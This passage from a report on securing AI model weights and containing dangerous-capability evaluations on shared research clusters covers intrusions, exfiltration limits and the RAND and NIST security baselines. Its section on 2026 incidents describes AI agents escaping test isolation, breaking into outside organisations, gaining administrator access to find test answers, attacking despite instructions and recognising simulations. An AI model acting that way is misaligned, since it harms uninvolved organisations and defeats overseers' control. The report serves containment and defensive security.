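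Logging every file read can also produce too much data. Training an image-recognition model on 1.3 million pictures, each in its own file, for 90 passes means opening files 117 million times. At 200 bytes per log entry, this one ordinary job would produce 23 GB of logs, and writing them could slow the storage for everybody. Logging only the folder with the restricted weights would produce far fewer entries, since five people might open it a few dozen times a day. Those entries would also be more informative, because any read by someone outside the group is a reason to act.

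Software that learns what normal jobs look like and flags the others tends to raise far more false alarms than real ones, because attacks are rare. If a cluster runs 5,000 jobs a day and one job a month is malicious, a detector that catches 95 per cent of bad jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones would produce about 50 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person more than eight hours, and only about one alarm in 1,600 would be real. To produce only one false alarm a day, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.02 per cent of good jobs. Cryptocurrency mining should be easier to detect than theft, though at Lengau the users noticed it first.

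Monitoring also competes with other expenses for funding. According to 凤凰网, Fugaku's running costs for the 2026 financial year are about 14 billion yen (88 million US dollars), including about 13 billion for electricity, utilities and other operations. RIKEN acknowledged that its spending on security is small by comparison. An outside company watches Isambard-AI's logs around the clock, a paid service that smaller centres may be unable to afford.

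### How long intruders have gone unnoticed

| Intrusion | How it came to light | Time before anyone noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bath, 2020 | A warning about another centre | About eight days, if the intruders arrived on 3 May, the earliest date Bath allowed for |
| Tianjin, 2026 (alleged) | The seller advertised the data | About six months, by the seller's account |
| Lengau, 2026 | Users complained that the machine was slow | Not published |
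| Fugaku, 2026 | A maintenance contractor saw suspicious traffic | Two days |

These cases probably make detection look better than it is, because the table can't include intrusions that nobody has noticed. Fugaku is the only case in which monitoring found the intruders. *User Info of Fugaku Supercomputer May Have Been Leaked* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports the contractor's role.

Two days is quick by these standards but still far too slow to prevent the theft of a file. According to the timeline in 日本時事新聞, RIKEN confirmed the intrusion on the afternoon of 13 November and took another five and a half hours to isolate the system that the intruders had come through. A 10 Gbit/s line could have carried 25 TB in that time, or nearly 180 copies of our model. Staff cut off outside access to the whole machine six hours later, and did not stop all running and queued jobs until the afternoon of 15 November.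 If an allowance of 1 GB a day had been in force from 10 November until outside access ended, the intruders could have taken at most about 5 GB, less than 4 per cent of the model.

It is also hard to work out afterwards what a thief took. In its first report, on 16 November, RIKEN listed research files among the data that might have left, but said it had found no concrete evidence of leaked research results. Staff then rechecked the logs with the help of AI. By 20 November they had found that the intruders had also accessed the addresses, employers and phone numbers of Fugaku's 4,222 affected users, according to 日本時事新聞. The second report added nothing about research files. A day later, *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that RIKEN still didn't know what had left its network.

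The second search is mildly encouraging because the traces had been in the logs all along and software helped people find them within days. But the traces showed only that data had been accessed, not whether it had been taken, so RIKEN chose to treat the personal data as leaked. A centre hosting someone's unreleased model would have to treat the weights the same way. If it kept a count of every byte leaving the restricted storage, on a machine the intruders couldn't reach, it might be able to rule out that they had taken a full copy.

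Fugaku was still closed in early December, GameBusiness.jp reported, so staff will not cut off a whole national machine on a suspicion. Cutting off one project's storage is much easier to justify. Our model could be copied out in under two minutes, so a program should block the connection as soon as the project exceeds its allowance, and staff can ask the researchers about it afterwards. If the alarm is false, five people lose an evening's work.

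## Running dangerous-capability evaluations on a shared machine

The defences described so far protect researchers' work from intruders and other users, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation, the researcher's own job may attack the cluster. If a test asks an AI model to break into computers and gives it the tools to try, the model may break into computers it was not meant to attack, as happened at several organisations in 2026.

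### What an evaluation puts on the cluster

In the simplest evaluations, the model answers a list of questions, and a person or a program marks the answers. In an agent test, the model works through a long task by writing commands, which software runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer set up for the test. In tests of hacking ability, the sandbox is often part of a simulated network where the agent has to find a hidden piece of data.

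Secrecy and containment are separate needs. A set of questions about weapons should be kept secret, but a model that can only write answers doesn't need containment because it can't access other systems. An agent attempting a public hacking exercise does need containment, even though the exercise isn't secret.

| Part of the evaluation | Does it need secrecy? | Does it need containment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
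| Public model | No | Only if software runs its commands |
| Restricted or unreleased weights | Yes | The same |
| Model with its refusals trained away | Mainly if the original is restricted | The same, with more reason for care |
| Evaluation software | No; AISI gives its own away | No |
| Sandbox and the tools in it | Only if the tasks are private | Yes |
| Questions and answers | Yes, if they are private or hazardous | No |
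| Transcripts | Yes, until somebody has checked them | No |
| Scores | Usually not, unless the model is unreleased | No, though they need protection from tampering |

Transcripts are easy to overlook because they look like ordinary logs. When AISI and Anthropic jointly investigated one of the 2026 incidents, they let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted versions (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). A university could do the same with two file-sharing groups on its cluster.

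The same investigation used agent tests that need almost no containment, because a second AI model generated a plausible fake result for every command and nothing ran on a real computer. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models this way in 100 scenarios. But they left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The safest kind of test may therefore be least informative about the most capable models.

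### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and datasets. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during tests of hacking ability. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, largely to find the test answers. They also gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported OpenAI's sandboxes. This access is the most worrying detail for a university because it is the same kind of failure as a job taking over the machine it runs on.

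In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw models reach the internet without permission during training. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. An alert led staff to the intrusion on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first sign. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also finds that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. A university group that trains agents by trial and error would therefore need containment during training as well as testing.

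OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in six of 141,006 test runs, its models gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The test environment, which belonged to a partner company, Irregular, was meant to have no internet connection. Anthropic had told the models that it had none, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left one open. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. A spot check of 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six runs.

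AISI also had an incident that month, on systems where it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July and triggered a security alert on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

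A mistake like the one at Anthropic and Irregular is probably the most likely failure at a university, because it requires only an unchecked connection. Getting past real isolation, as OpenAI's models did, requires a much more capable model. But universities can't rely on their models lacking that capability for long. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon, and in mid-2026 AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

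Telling a model to behave is useful but unreliable. In one of Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 worked from a summary of its earlier progress that included an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. (Such an instruction would normally come from the user or the developer, which might carry more weight.)

The choice of tasks also matters. The test behind OpenAI's incident had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the intrusion. AISI found that errors in its instructions had made some runs look impossible to the agent, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that problem. Evaluators can correct faulty tasks fairly easily, but they can't just drop the hardest ones, because they need tasks that no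 model has solved to find out whether a new model can do more.

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagreed about how far the EU's AI Act applies in such cases. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December. It also cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. These duties fall on companies that develop models, so a university testing someone else's model is in a different position, but it would be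 unwise to assume that calling a test "research" is enough to exempt it.

### What containment requires

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was ready to resume most evaluations by 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and revising its test designs. Anthropic now argues that a test environment must be as secure as any other system its models run on. The statements from AISI and the companies support five requirements, some of which an ordinary cluster can easily meet.

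| Requirement | Why | On an ordinary cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No outside network | Open access played a part at AISI and Anthropic; AISI now requires a reason for allowing it | Possible for chosen nodes, if the team installs all its software beforehand |
| Disposable sandboxes | At AISI and OpenAI, agents used things that earlier agents had left behind | Difficult, because jobs usually share the node's kernel and the cluster's storage |
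| Separate credentials | Models used logins that they found during the incidents | Easy, with an account that holds no keys and belongs to no other project |
| Dedicated nodes | Anthropic runs these tests on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive systems | Easy to reserve, but the nodes still connect to the shared storage and scheduler |
| A person able to stop the run | AISI could end every run within an hour of the alert | Easy during the day, harder at night |

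Blocking internet access requires checking every path to the internet. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection, but they could reach an internal service for installing software. A cluster has many such services, including login nodes, data transfer nodes and local copies of software collections, and any that can reach the internet is a possible way out. Anthropic says that carefully checking every path before testing would have helped it find its problem sooner.

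Separate credentials matter more on a cluster than in a company's purpose-built sandbox, because an agent inside a normal Slurm job could read the job owner's other projects and any private keys in their home directory. Isambard-AI gives each project a separate account, which removes much of this risk if the evaluation has its own project. An agent can also learn a good deal without any keys. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. On a cluster with default settings, an agent would find many more names and dates in the job queue alone.

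Making the sandbox disposable is the hardest part. Containers are quick to replace, but an agent that finds a kernel flaw may escape from one. AISI has built a benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, to measure whether agents can escape. A cluster without virtual machines can instead restart the whole node from a clean copy after each run. If a restart takes an hour, 122 runs like AISI's would waste 488 GPU hours on nodes with four GPUs. Restarting the node also wouldn't remove anything the agent had written to shared storage.

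A better arrangement would be to keep the agent's commands off the cluster. The model needs GPUs, but the sandbox usually doesn't. Our 140 GB model could run on two GPUs of a reserved node, where it would only read and write text. A small separate server would run the commands in virtual machines, and a controlling program would pass text between the two. Setting up a few ordinary computers with good isolation is much easier for the university than adding virtual machines to a supercomputer. The server must have no route to the cluster's storage or management network, since OpenAI also ran its sandboxes as virtual machines and its agents still reached the cluster behind them. This set-up would not suit tasks in which the agent has to train models on GPUs.

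Someone also has to monitor agents while they run. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring after three days of activity, and AISI has since added monitoring designed to flag or block an agent's actions as they happen. A university team without such a system could set the scheduler to end each job after a few hours and require a person's approval before the next one starts, so that no agent works unattended all night. This would slow long tests but require no new software. Stopping a job does not undo what the agent has already done elsewhere, and AISI had to work with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what its agent had left there.

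### What AISI does on Isambard-AI

Two AISI projects on Isambard-AI are public. One is the study of malicious training documents described earlier. In the other, AISI worked with Geodesic Research, which trained language models from scratch on invented news, research articles and fiction about AI. The University of Bristol reports that stories about badly behaved AI made the models more inclined to deceive and seek power, while stories about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect, even when they made up only 0.1 per cent of the training data. This safety research doesn't need a developer's secret weights or an agent with hacking tools, so an ordinary research cluster suits it.

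There is no public evidence that AISI has tested unreleased models on Isambard-AI. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four closed models, including an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. The paper does not name Isambard-AI or any other cluster. The cyber tests that went wrong in July ran in virtual machines in AISI's own research environment, and Isambard-AI does not normally offer virtual machines. AISI may do other work on Isambard-AI that it doesn't publicise. Watson and colleagues mention that AISI's users are interested in keeping models isolated, which suggests that AISI wants to run more sensitive work on the machine than it has described.

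Isambard-AI's rules limit which dangerous-capability evaluations can run on it. University of Bristol's *Access Terms* forbid material classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest of the UK government's classification tiers. Users may handle material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, but they have to apply the extra controls themselves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) argued that only governments can run national-security evaluations, because they require very sensitive knowledge. A test that contains knowledge classified above OFFICIAL may not run on Isambard-AI, however well its users isolate it.

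Other terms fit these evaluations badly:

- Users must not send malicious software or try to breach the system's security, which a hacking agent might do in the course of its test.
- The user's institution is responsible for everything that happens under its accounts, whether or not it authorised the activity. This presumably includes whatever an agent does.
- The university limits its own liability to £1,000 in most cases, far less than a lost or stolen model would be worth.
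- Users undertake to share useful results with the public, which is awkward when the result is a working attack.

The operators can halt any program or slow any data transfer to protect the system, so they have clear authority to stop a dangerous run. A team planning a hacking evaluation should first get the university's written agreement, including who will stop the run and how to reach them at night.

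### Local weights or remote access

A university can avoid storing restricted weights by testing a model over the internet, through its developer's interface.

| | Weights on the university's cluster | Developer's interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which models | Public ones, and any that a developer will lend | The newest released models, and some unreleased ones by agreement |
| View of the model's workings | Complete | Whatever the developer chooses to show |
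| Removing refusals | Researchers can retrain the model | The developer has to do it or allow it |
| Repeating a test years later | Possible while the file survives | Possible while the developer keeps that version running |
| Protecting the weights | The university | The developer |
| Keeping the questions secret | The university | Both, because the developer's computers receive them |
| Containing an agent | The university | Whoever runs the sandbox, often still the university |

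Souly and colleagues' study shows what remote testers can miss. The researchers counted how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. With reasoning turned on, the early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not read its full reasoning, as they could with Anthropic's models, so its score of zero is weak evidence that it did not suspect a test. For one comparison they had to use the released version of Opus 4.5 because the early one was no longer available. Two of the models often refused to take part in the scenarios, which left less evidence of how they would behave if they complied. Researchers with the weights could have kept the early version and trained the refusals away.

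Agreements can close much of this gap. By the time of its incident investigation, AISI could read the full reasoning of every model it analysed, including OpenAI's, and the developers had switched off their cyber filters for it. But a government institute has more bargaining power than a university group. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts about how outsiders could get secure access. Google supported the project. A common framework would help universities most, because few could negotiate such terms alone.

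Remote access makes the developer responsible for protecting the weights, which it is usually much better equipped to do. The evaluator remains responsible for containment. AISI was testing other companies' models, but the agents acted from AISI's systems, so AISI had to stop them and warn the people affected. Dividing the work can also create gaps, as Anthropic and Irregular discovered, so the contract should specify who checks the sandbox's connections.

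It makes sense for most university groups to study public models locally, where they can examine and retrain them, and to test restricted models remotely. Developers may not share restricted weights anyway. OpenAI (2026) encrypted the internal model behind its incident and withdrew its own researchers' access, and a company that does this is unlikely to send similar weights to a shared cluster. Groups can use neither approach on a model that its developer keeps entirely to itself, as OpenAI did with that one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent assessors inside the company to examine such models, so the developer would keep the weights and still be responsible for securing them.

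## What security baseline the published standards ask for

A university that holds restricted weights needs to know how much protection is enough, and the developer who lends them needs a way to check that protection. Two publications come closest to setting a standard. NIST's Special Publication 800-234 adapts the US government's general list of security controls to computing clusters. RAND's 2024 report on model weights sorts attackers by ability and lists the measures that should stop each kind. But NIST wrote for clusters in general and RAND for AI companies, so neither describes a cluster that 2,000 people share and that also holds a dangerous model.

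### NIST's overlay for clusters

NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, lists security controls for risks ranging from failed logins to water damage. An organisation usually starts from a preset selection of these controls, called a baseline, chosen by how much harm a breach would do. SP 800-234 is an overlay that adapts the catalogue to computing clusters. It starts from the moderate baseline, which is for systems where a breach would be serious but not catastrophic, and adds advice where a cluster differs from an office network. Universities can adopt it voluntarily.

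The final version came out on 4 May 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. In it, Guo and colleagues tailor 60 controls to clusters. The public draft from a year earlier, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), used the same baseline and tailored the same number. The details below come from the draft, and the final wording may differ. The draft lists 288 controls, so the other 228 apply to a cluster exactly as they would to an office.

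The authors include Prout and Reuther from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, along with staff from NASA and the US nuclear weapons laboratories. They know how clusters work in practice, and many of their changes give up some security for speed.

Under the draft, a user needs a second factor to enter the cluster but can then move between nodes without another check, as long as they keep the same identity. This is hard to avoid, since a user running a program on 50 nodes can't be expected to enter 50 codes. However, an intruder who takes over an open session can go wherever its owner can. The draft also notes that "the time to re-authenticate is often set to infinity", because a repeated check could interrupt a download or a debugging session. It suggests a screen lock on the user's own computer instead, which stops a passer-by but not someone who has logged in from another computer with stolen credentials.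 Administrators must still re-authenticate at normal intervals.

Connections to the outside need encryption, but the draft says that "encrypting traffic over internal connections may not be practical at this time" and lets a centre rely on a private network instead. Our 140 GB model could therefore travel from storage to a compute node unencrypted. A project can prevent this without the centre's help by encrypting the file and decrypting it only on the node.

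The draft allows software that users write to run with ordinary rights, because nobody can keep a list of approved programs up to date when users write their own. This is less strict than allowing only approved programs, so the centre should compensate by separating users and projects from one another and keeping their programs out of the management and storage zones.

The advice on logs is easier to miss and probably worse for anyone guarding a model. Because heavy logging can slow a cluster, the draft prioritises logging in the management zone, then the access zone, and puts storage and compute nodes last. A thief would read the weights from the storage or compute nodes. A centre can follow this advice and still log every read of one restricted folder.

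The draft also limits integrity checks to system software, since checking an entire shared file system is infeasible. These checks would therefore not reveal that someone had swapped or altered a model. The project can again protect itself by comparing the model file's digital fingerprint with a copy of the fingerprint kept elsewhere. The check should take minutes for a 140 GB file.

The draft sets no fixed deadline for patching. Each centre chooses its own, and jobs still running after that deadline need "special handling", which the draft does not define. After the kernel flaws of 2026, patching is the part that most needs a stricter rule.

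The draft's only specific instruction for GPUs is that a centre should check that "user data in the accelerator is cleared" before anyone else gets the GPU. This rule is good and easy to follow. It covers users who take turns on a GPU, but does not specify how to separate users who share one at the same time.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap when they write that "an HPC system that supports multi-tenancy may need its own security overlay". If any group that shares hardware with others counts as a tenant, nearly every academic cluster is multi-tenant and may need such an overlay.

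*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published in July, examines how AI data centres differ from scientific clusters. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users want to keep their data private, a model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from the users. The same three parties are involved when a university hosts a borrowed model. Guo and Tomlinson find that AI data centres lack established security standards, and they offer their analysis as groundwork for future guidelines. Their remedies, such as confidential computing and limits on outgoing data at high-security sites, are general.

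### RAND's attackers and levels

Each of RAND's five levels corresponds to one class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack targets at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets or make a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups, the best of which can run more than 100 a year |
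| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software and bribing employees to an armed break-in. Experts scored how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. Eight are probably beyond the first three classes but feasible for states. The scores are rough averages for a single operation against a company with ordinary defences, so an attacker who keeps trying has better odds.

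RAND's most useful warning for a university is that strong security in one area does not make up for weak security in another. One of the 38 attack methods it lists is finding a less secure copy of the model. A centre could encrypt a model, reserve nodes for it and monitor its traffic, and still have it stolen because a student left a copy in a public folder.

**SL2** consists mostly of good practice applied without exceptions. People who handle the weights log in with a hardware key. The weights are encrypted on the servers, and the decryption keys are kept in a separate system. Qualified staff are on call at all hours. Nobody may copy the weights so that they become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". Weights in an ordinary project folder on a research cluster are such a file, so a cluster fails this requirement by default. It can comply by providing an encrypted store, if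 users consistently keep the weights there.

SL2 does not cover insiders, who in a company are employees. Every user of a cluster can already run programs on it, so each user, and anyone who steals their login, has part of an insider's advantage. SL2's measures therefore probably protect a cluster less than RAND's definition suggests. The 2020 intruders also seem to have had a previously unknown way to gain root access, and RAND tells defenders to assume attackers have such an advantage only at SL3 and above.

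**SL3** requires weights to be stored on dedicated devices, which may not also be used for less secure purposes or, in particular, serve other organisations. This rules out the normal way of running an academic cluster. Shared storage certainly wouldn't qualify, and a node that the scheduler reserves for one project and then returns to the queue probably wouldn't either.

SL3 also stops authorised researchers from reading the weights directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests three ways for them to work:

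- They can use a restricted interface, which for ordinary use accepts a question and returns only the model's answer.
- They can run their own programs beside the weights, with a strict limit on everything that comes out.
- They can work freely on a network with no outside connection, in a place where nobody can bring storage devices in or out.

For the second option, RAND gives the example of a limit below 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. For our model, that is less than 1.4 GB a year, or 3.8 MB a day, which is enough for about 1,900 answers of 375 words. An allowance of 1 GB a day would suit researchers much better but is 260 times larger. RAND also warns that a compressed copy or part of a model may be enough for a thief, and advises basing the limit on a tenth of the model's actual size or less. The daily allowance would then fall to about 190 answers. A large evaluation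 could run under that limit only if a program marked the answers alongside the model and sent out just the scores.

RAND's other example is a monthly quota of 1 GB for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. RAND assumes models of a terabyte or more. Our model takes up 35 GB when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, so someone who controlled all 50 accounts could copy it out in three weeks. A university that used these numbers for a smaller model would have much weaker protection than RAND intended.

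Some SL3 requirements are easy for a small project to meet. Under SL3, at most 50 people may work with the weights on an isolated network and at most 20 may copy them, and our project has five members. Other requirements are far out of reach. The security team should have at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of the organisation's staff if that is more, but BriCS has about 35 people in total.

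**SL4** moves the most important protections, including the limit on output, from software into hardware and adds confidential computing. The security team should be able to find unknown flaws itself and have experience dealing with intelligence agencies. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about limits on output, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

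### The requirements side by side

Each of RAND's levels includes the measures of the levels below it. "None" marks a gap.

| Control | SP 800-234 (2025 draft) | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login | Second factor on entry, then free movement under the same identity | Second factor, such as a text message | Hardware key, needed again after about a minute | Two people approve changes to sensitive code | Secure hardware for access |
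| Patching | The centre sets the deadline | Two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | 21 days for production systems | 7 days for critical fixes on production systems | As SL3, with much less software exposed |
| Co-location | Normal, with separation between users | No restriction | No restriction | Dedicated machines for the weights | Isolated storage for the weights |
| GPU clearing | Before the next user | None | None | None, though dedicated machines reduce the need | Confidential computing, but no separate rule on clearing |
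| Encryption | Outside connections and chosen stored data | Best effort | Stored weights, and any link that carries them | As SL2 | Also during use |
| Outgoing data | Inspection, if necessary of a copy of the traffic | Trust in staff | Control or regular searches for stray copies | Restricted interface, strict limit or isolated network | Limit enforced by hardware |
| Staff vetting | Screening, with no special rule for clusters | None | None | Background checks, then screening every six months for people with access | Occasional integrity tests |
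| Outside testing | Independent assessors who know clusters, but no penetration test | None | Review and penetration test by an accredited firm | Attack by an elite team that has the system's design and a staff login | Repeated attempts to steal the weights |

Bath's annual updates would not have met even SL1. EGI's deadlines of 13 and 8 days in 2026 fall between SL2 and SL3. Even seven days is slow for a shared cluster, because attack code for Copy Fail was public within a day and any user could have run it. RAND's deadlines suit a company whose customers can't run programs on its servers. A cluster that adopts them would need to close logins or disconnect the restricted storage until it has installed the fix.

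The requirements in the encryption row conflict. SL2 forbids sending readable weights over an unencrypted link, but NIST's draft overlay exempts a cluster's internal traffic from encryption. A centre can therefore comply with the overlay and still fall short of SL2, unless the project encrypts the weights file itself.

No row covers an AI agent that attacks the cluster from inside. Guo and Tomlinson count agents among possible insiders, but the practical rules for containing them come from the organisations that had incidents in 2026.

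Some universities already meet part of this list. SL3 includes NIST's SP 800-171, which sets requirements for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. US universities with such contracts have to meet it on the systems that handle this information, often in a separate enclave. In the UK, the Isambard team planned an assessment under the government's Cyber Assessment Framework, which looks at what an organisation's security achieves and leaves most of the methods up to it. Success under either scheme is good evidence that a centre manages its accounts, keeps logs and can handle an incident, but little evidence of how well it protects GPUs or model weights. SP 800-171 is also only one item in SL3. RAND stresses that its levels are benchmarks, not a compliance scheme, so a university can't show a developer an official SL3 certificate.

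### What the highest level would involve

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of what it would take in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a task force of people from AI companies, government and data centres that wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose knowledge is years ahead of the public's, with several years to work and up to $1 billion to spend.

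In this design, the company's research network has no connection to the outside world. The models on it are kept in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, where only tested and signed code may run. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and staff carry anything larger on encrypted disks. People enter the surrounding rooms in pairs, without phones or other wireless devices, and those without the highest of five clearances need an escort.

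A university could not run a general research service under the draft's rules, because they ban interactive coding inside the enclaves and much academic work consists of changing a program, running it and changing it again. The draft's division of labour is still useful, since only work that needs the weights has to happen near them. The suggestion to process a model's output inside the enclave before releasing it would also help a university stay within a tight limit on outgoing data.

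Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether software can recognise malicious content in incoming data, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. They also treat misaligned AI models as a kind of insider threat, but leave specific measures against them to a later version. A university that tests agents therefore can't take its containment rules from this standard, the strictest available.

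### Four cases

RAND and NIST don't assign levels to the kinds of material found on academic clusters, so choosing a level for each kind takes judgement. A sensible starting point is to ask who would gain from stealing the material and whether they could get it more easily elsewhere.

RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a model that anyone can download. The ordinary overlay is enough for such a model, mainly to protect the machine and its other users. Tampering is still a risk, because a copy with a hidden backdoor could spoil months of research. The project should check the file's fingerprint against the developer's when it downloads the model and again before important experiments.

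If a model is public, SL2 seems a reasonable target for a copy with its refusals removed, together with a rule that the team deletes the copy when the study ends. A capable group can remove the refusals itself, so it has little reason to break into a university. The people who would gain most from stealing the copy are those without the skill or hardware to do the training, and they are roughly the attackers that SL2 should stop. A limit on outgoing data may not help much, because researchers often store the changes that remove refusals as a small set of additional weights. If the original model is restricted, the copy needs at least as much protection as the original.

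A thief can't get a developer's unreleased weights elsewhere, and the thief may be a state. SL3 looks like the minimum, and SL4 would be appropriate if the model has abilities that intelligence agencies want. A shared cluster can't reach SL3, however well its staff run it, because SL3 requires dedicated machines. SL3 also requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the developer itself, and bars third-party services from the weights. Read strictly, those rules would stop a developer from lending the weights to a university's computing centre, although RAND did consider cases where another organisation runs the model on its own premises. Unless the university has dedicated machines, it should test such a model through the developer's interface.

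RAND's security levels address weight theft, and several of the measures depend on weights being large, so they do little to protect hazardous evaluation results such as a page of text that explains a working attack. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model's outputs as critical assets, and they warn that bandwidth limits work only when the protected file is much larger than the data that legitimately leaves. RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights covers secrets that can be as small as that page of text.

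For results like these, the number of people who can read them and the number of copies matter more. The safest place to keep them is probably a small encrypted system away from the cluster that logs every reader and requires a second person to approve every export. The required level of security depends on the content. A record of a software attack loses most of its value once everyone has patched the flaw, but correct instructions for a weapon may stay dangerous for decades.

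### When open models are only months behind

Protection at SL3 or above is expensive, and the advantage it protects may be short-lived. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reported a gap of six to seven months in October, close to AISI's estimate of four to seven months. Someone who steals a newly released closed model therefore gains a few months over someone who waits for an open one. A university might need longer than that to build an SL4 facility.

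But attackers can do a lot in a few months. They were using Copy Fail within days of its publication, and agents in AISI's tests acted against real people and organisations within three days, although nobody had asked them to. A thief would be trying to cause harm and could run many copies of the model with no developer watching. Defenders can also use those months to find and fix flaws with a closed model before everybody has a similar one, but they lose that advantage if attackers steal the model first.

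The published gaps between open and closed models may also understate what a thief would gain from the weights that most need protection. They cover closed models that are already on the market, but a developer might lend a model for testing before its release. An average score can also hide a gap in the ability that made the model sensitive. For example, an open model could match a closed one in mathematics and programming but be well behind it in biology.

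For an unreleased model with strong cyber abilities, the reply seems stronger than the objection, and it justifies serious protection for the months when the model is ahead. But the objection weakens the case for a university to spend years and a large budget on a permanent SL4 facility, because any one model would need it only briefly.

The size of the gap can also help a centre choose a limit on outgoing data. If open models will catch up with the borrowed model in 200 days, and a thief needs only a tenth of its 140 GB, a shared limit of 70 MB a day would stretch the theft over those 200 days while still letting the project export 35,000 answers a day. This limit is far more workable than RAND's example of 1 per cent a year. It is also less cautious, because it assumes that the intruder finds no other way out and that the forecast is right. The centre should therefore review the limit every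 few months. Once an open model matches the borrowed one in the abilities that made it sensitive, the centre can ask the developer whether ordinary storage is enough.

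## Academic openness, and separate enclaves as an answer

Vetted staff, dedicated machines and tight limits on outgoing data are hard to combine with how universities work, and some universities avoid the problem by keeping sensitive data off their clusters. Davenport reports that Bath's policy in 2020 was "No sensitive data on HPC". This policy costs nothing, and it let Bath reopen its cluster without knowing whether intruders had copied anything. But if every university followed it, only companies and governments could examine restricted models closely. A researcher who still needed such a model might keep it on a departmental server with less protection than the cluster.

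### Where academic habits and controls conflict

People join and leave universities all the time, and many come from abroad. RAND's SL3 includes background checks on people with access to the weights, then screening every six months. If all 2,000 users of a cluster counted as having access, that would mean 4,000 screenings a year, not counting checks on newcomers, compared with ten for a five-person project. Vetting is therefore realistic only for a small group, and it helps only if the other 1,995 users can't reach the group's files.

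Sharing can be a condition of getting computing time. AI safety is one of the focus areas of the NAIRR pilot, which gives US researchers free computing. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, "all project results must be open and publishable", and teams should make everything they produce public as far as possible. On a plain reading, a team that used this computing to train the refusals out of a model should release the result. "As far as possible" presumably leaves room to hold back something dangerous, but the team has to justify keeping it secret, whereas under a need-to-know rule the person who wants to share it has to justify sharing.

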